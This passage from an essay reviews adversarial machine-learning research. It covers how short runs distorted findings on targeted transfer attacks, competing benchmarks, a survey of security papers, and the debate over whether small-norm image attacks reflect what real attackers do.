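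These results are strong evidence that inherited settings distorted findings about targeted attacks, but weaker evidence that the contest was to blame. The short runs dated from 2016, before the contest, and running the winner's method for longer would not have helped much, because momentum alone made little difference to targeted transfer. Input diversity, which did make a difference, came from a team that had entered the contest. Zhao and colleagues found that the success of untargeted attacks levelled off quickly, so short runs distorted those findings far less.

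Targeted transfer also remained difficult in some cases. Even with 300 steps and the logit loss, examples built on a single network made Inception v3 predict the target label at most 9.4 per cent of the time. Examples built on four networks produced the target label on Google's commercial image recognition service for 18 of 100 images.

Researchers have since adopted the longer runs. For example, *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) compares combinations of attacks using the logit loss and 300 steps. This is better practice, but a new attack may need more than 300 steps, so its inventors still have to check that its results have stopped improving.

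### Rerunning attacks under equal conditions

The contest's set-up was never a complete standard, since each team kept the parts it found useful. Several groups have therefore tried to rerun transfer attacks under the same conditions. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) benchmarks more than 30 methods and examines which image changes and optimisers work well together. *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts ten leading methods into one framework.

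Despite these efforts, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed hundreds of papers and found no standardised framework or criteria for evaluating transfer attacks. They warn that this may bias assessments of existing methods, and propose their own benchmark. The field has three competing benchmarks, which is a different problem from copying a single contest too closely.

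White-box attacks had a similar problem. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench because researchers showed that their new attacks beat older ones, but used different experiments, settings and numbers of passes through the model from one paper to the next. Many of these researchers had access to older attacks through CleverHans or Foolbox, but neither library required them to run those attacks for a fair number of steps.

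Equal settings are not always fair either. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested attacks on commercial cloud services and set κ, the confidence parameter of the Carlini-Wagner attack, to 0 because the other attacks had no such parameter. The paper acknowledges that a real attacker might prefer a large κ, and that its conclusions about attacks hold only for the chosen settings. Carlini and Wagner had introduced κ partly to make examples transfer, so setting it to 0 removed the feature most relevant to the test. Similarly, giving every attack 20 steps favours those that improve quickly and then stop improving.

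Results on research models may also be weak evidence about deployed systems. According to *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, recent studies report success rates above 95 per cent with fewer than 1,000 queries, but such attacks are less successful against cloud services. The paper attributes the gap to several common mistakes that make the attacks look more efficient than they are.

### What a count of papers can show

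*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) systematically counts how common such habits are. Case studies cannot show this, especially when two of them share most of their authors. The paper starts with all 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and keeps the 88 on attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Of these, 89 per cent tested only neural networks, 63 per cent focused on computer vision and 80 per cent ran experiments on benchmarks.

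These figures show that the field is narrow, but not why. The count begins in 2019, when all three libraries already existed, so it allows no comparison with research from before them. It covers security conferences, whereas many of the defences that Carlini and others broke came from machine learning conferences such as ICLR. It also includes poisoning, model theft and attacks on privacy. Apruzzese and colleagues' conference poster categorises papers by features such as type of data, family of attack and whether the code is public, but not by norm, budget or library.

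A better test of the libraries' influence would compare papers from before and after September 2016, when CleverHans began, or similar papers that did and did not use a library. Even then, other causes would be hard to rule out. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on the subject posted to a single preprint server in the two years before their 2018 history. CleverHans and Foolbox appeared at about that time, but interest in deep networks also surged then and would have produced many papers without the libraries.

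The 88 papers show one clear limit on the tools' influence. Foolbox grouped attacks by the access they need, but researchers still did not share a vocabulary for that access. Apruzzese and colleagues quote one paper whose "white-box" attacker knows the training data and another whose "white-box" attacker does not. A third paper uses "gray-box" for an attacker who knows nearly everything except the training data.

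### Did the tools narrow the field?

The most serious criticism of the tools is that researchers using them kept working on small changes to images while real attackers did something else. The underlying objection came from Gilmer and colleagues, who questioned in 2018 whether real attackers have any reason to stay within a small norm. The tools made small image changes the easiest problem to study. A user can run PGD on an image network in a few lines of code, but someone altering a malware file has to work out which changes will leave it able to run.

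Apruzzese and colleagues describe a realistic case in which a spammer wants to post a pornographic image on Facebook with a link for people to click. The people who see the post have never seen the original image, so the spammer can crop it, cover part of it or choose another one. He has no reason to limit the change in each pixel to 8/255. He also has to get past several layers of defences, some of which don't use machine learning, and may never learn which one stopped him.

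The same team looked for real attackers who use gradients and found none. They searched a public database of AI incidents and examined about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that a security company's detector had been uncertain about. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, most of the pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and a small sample of the others used tricks known for decades. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the first- and third-place teams relied only on their knowledge of the subject and needed 320 and 608 queries, respectively.

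This evidence is incomplete because the phishing sample contained only pages that left the detector unsure. A page that fooled it completely would not have been included. It is also hard to tell from a page whether its author computed a gradient. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title. They have shown that simple methods still work, which gives attackers a good reason not to bother with complicated ones.

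A reasonable defence of the simple problem is that, with a norm, a program can check whether an attack followed the rules. The 156 attacks in the 2017 contest could produce up to 780,000 altered images, and the organisers' program enforced the budget on all of them. Without a norm, people would have had to judge whether each image still showed the same object. Common budgets also let Croce and Hein retest dozens of defences and discover how many of the claims were wrong.

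A less restricted digital attacker can also make small changes, so a network that fails at 8/255 will fail against that attacker too. But a network that resists every change up to 8/255 may still fail if someone rotates the image or covers part of it. The small-norm problem is therefore a sound test of whether researchers can make a network robust to anything at all, though a good score does not mean that a product is secure.

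The history also suggests that the tools did not determine which problem researchers chose. The L-BFGS, FGSM and JSMA attacks, which use the L2, L-infinity and L0 norms respectively, all predate CleverHans. Researchers working on deep networks had not adopted AdversariaLib, and wrote tools to suit their existing interest in small changes to images.

The shared tools did not all favour the same kind of attack. CleverHans contained mostly white-box attacks, but Foolbox also promoted attacks that need only the model's label, and the 2017 and 2018 contests gave attackers no access to a target's gradients. This is good evidence that the tools did not confine researchers to white-box attacks. It does not rebut the complaint about images and norms, since both contests used photographs and measured every change with a norm. The tools probably strengthened a preference that researchers already had.

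Apruzzese and colleagues note that Gilmer's paper has a similar bias, because it deals mostly with computer vision and deep learning. In other areas, the small-norm problem may not apply. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes gradient-based attacks on network intrusion detection systems as a powerful research tool but not a practical threat, because attackers cannot see the model's gradients, outsiders are not supposed to be able to query it, and the features depend on one another, so an attacker can't change each one freely. The paper regards simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as the most practical attacks. This conclusion suits the paper's argument against expensive defences, but the point about dependent features is hard to dispute.

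Researchers disagree about whether a defence is useful if it works only against attackers with limited knowledge. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in such defences because these attackers are more common, whereas Athalye and Carlini had dismissed an attacker unaware of the defence as too weak a test. The value of such a defence depends on who is attacking and how much harm a failure would do. A spam filter that stops most spammers is useful even if an expert can get past it, but a face recognition system that controls entry to a secure building fails if it lets in even one expert.
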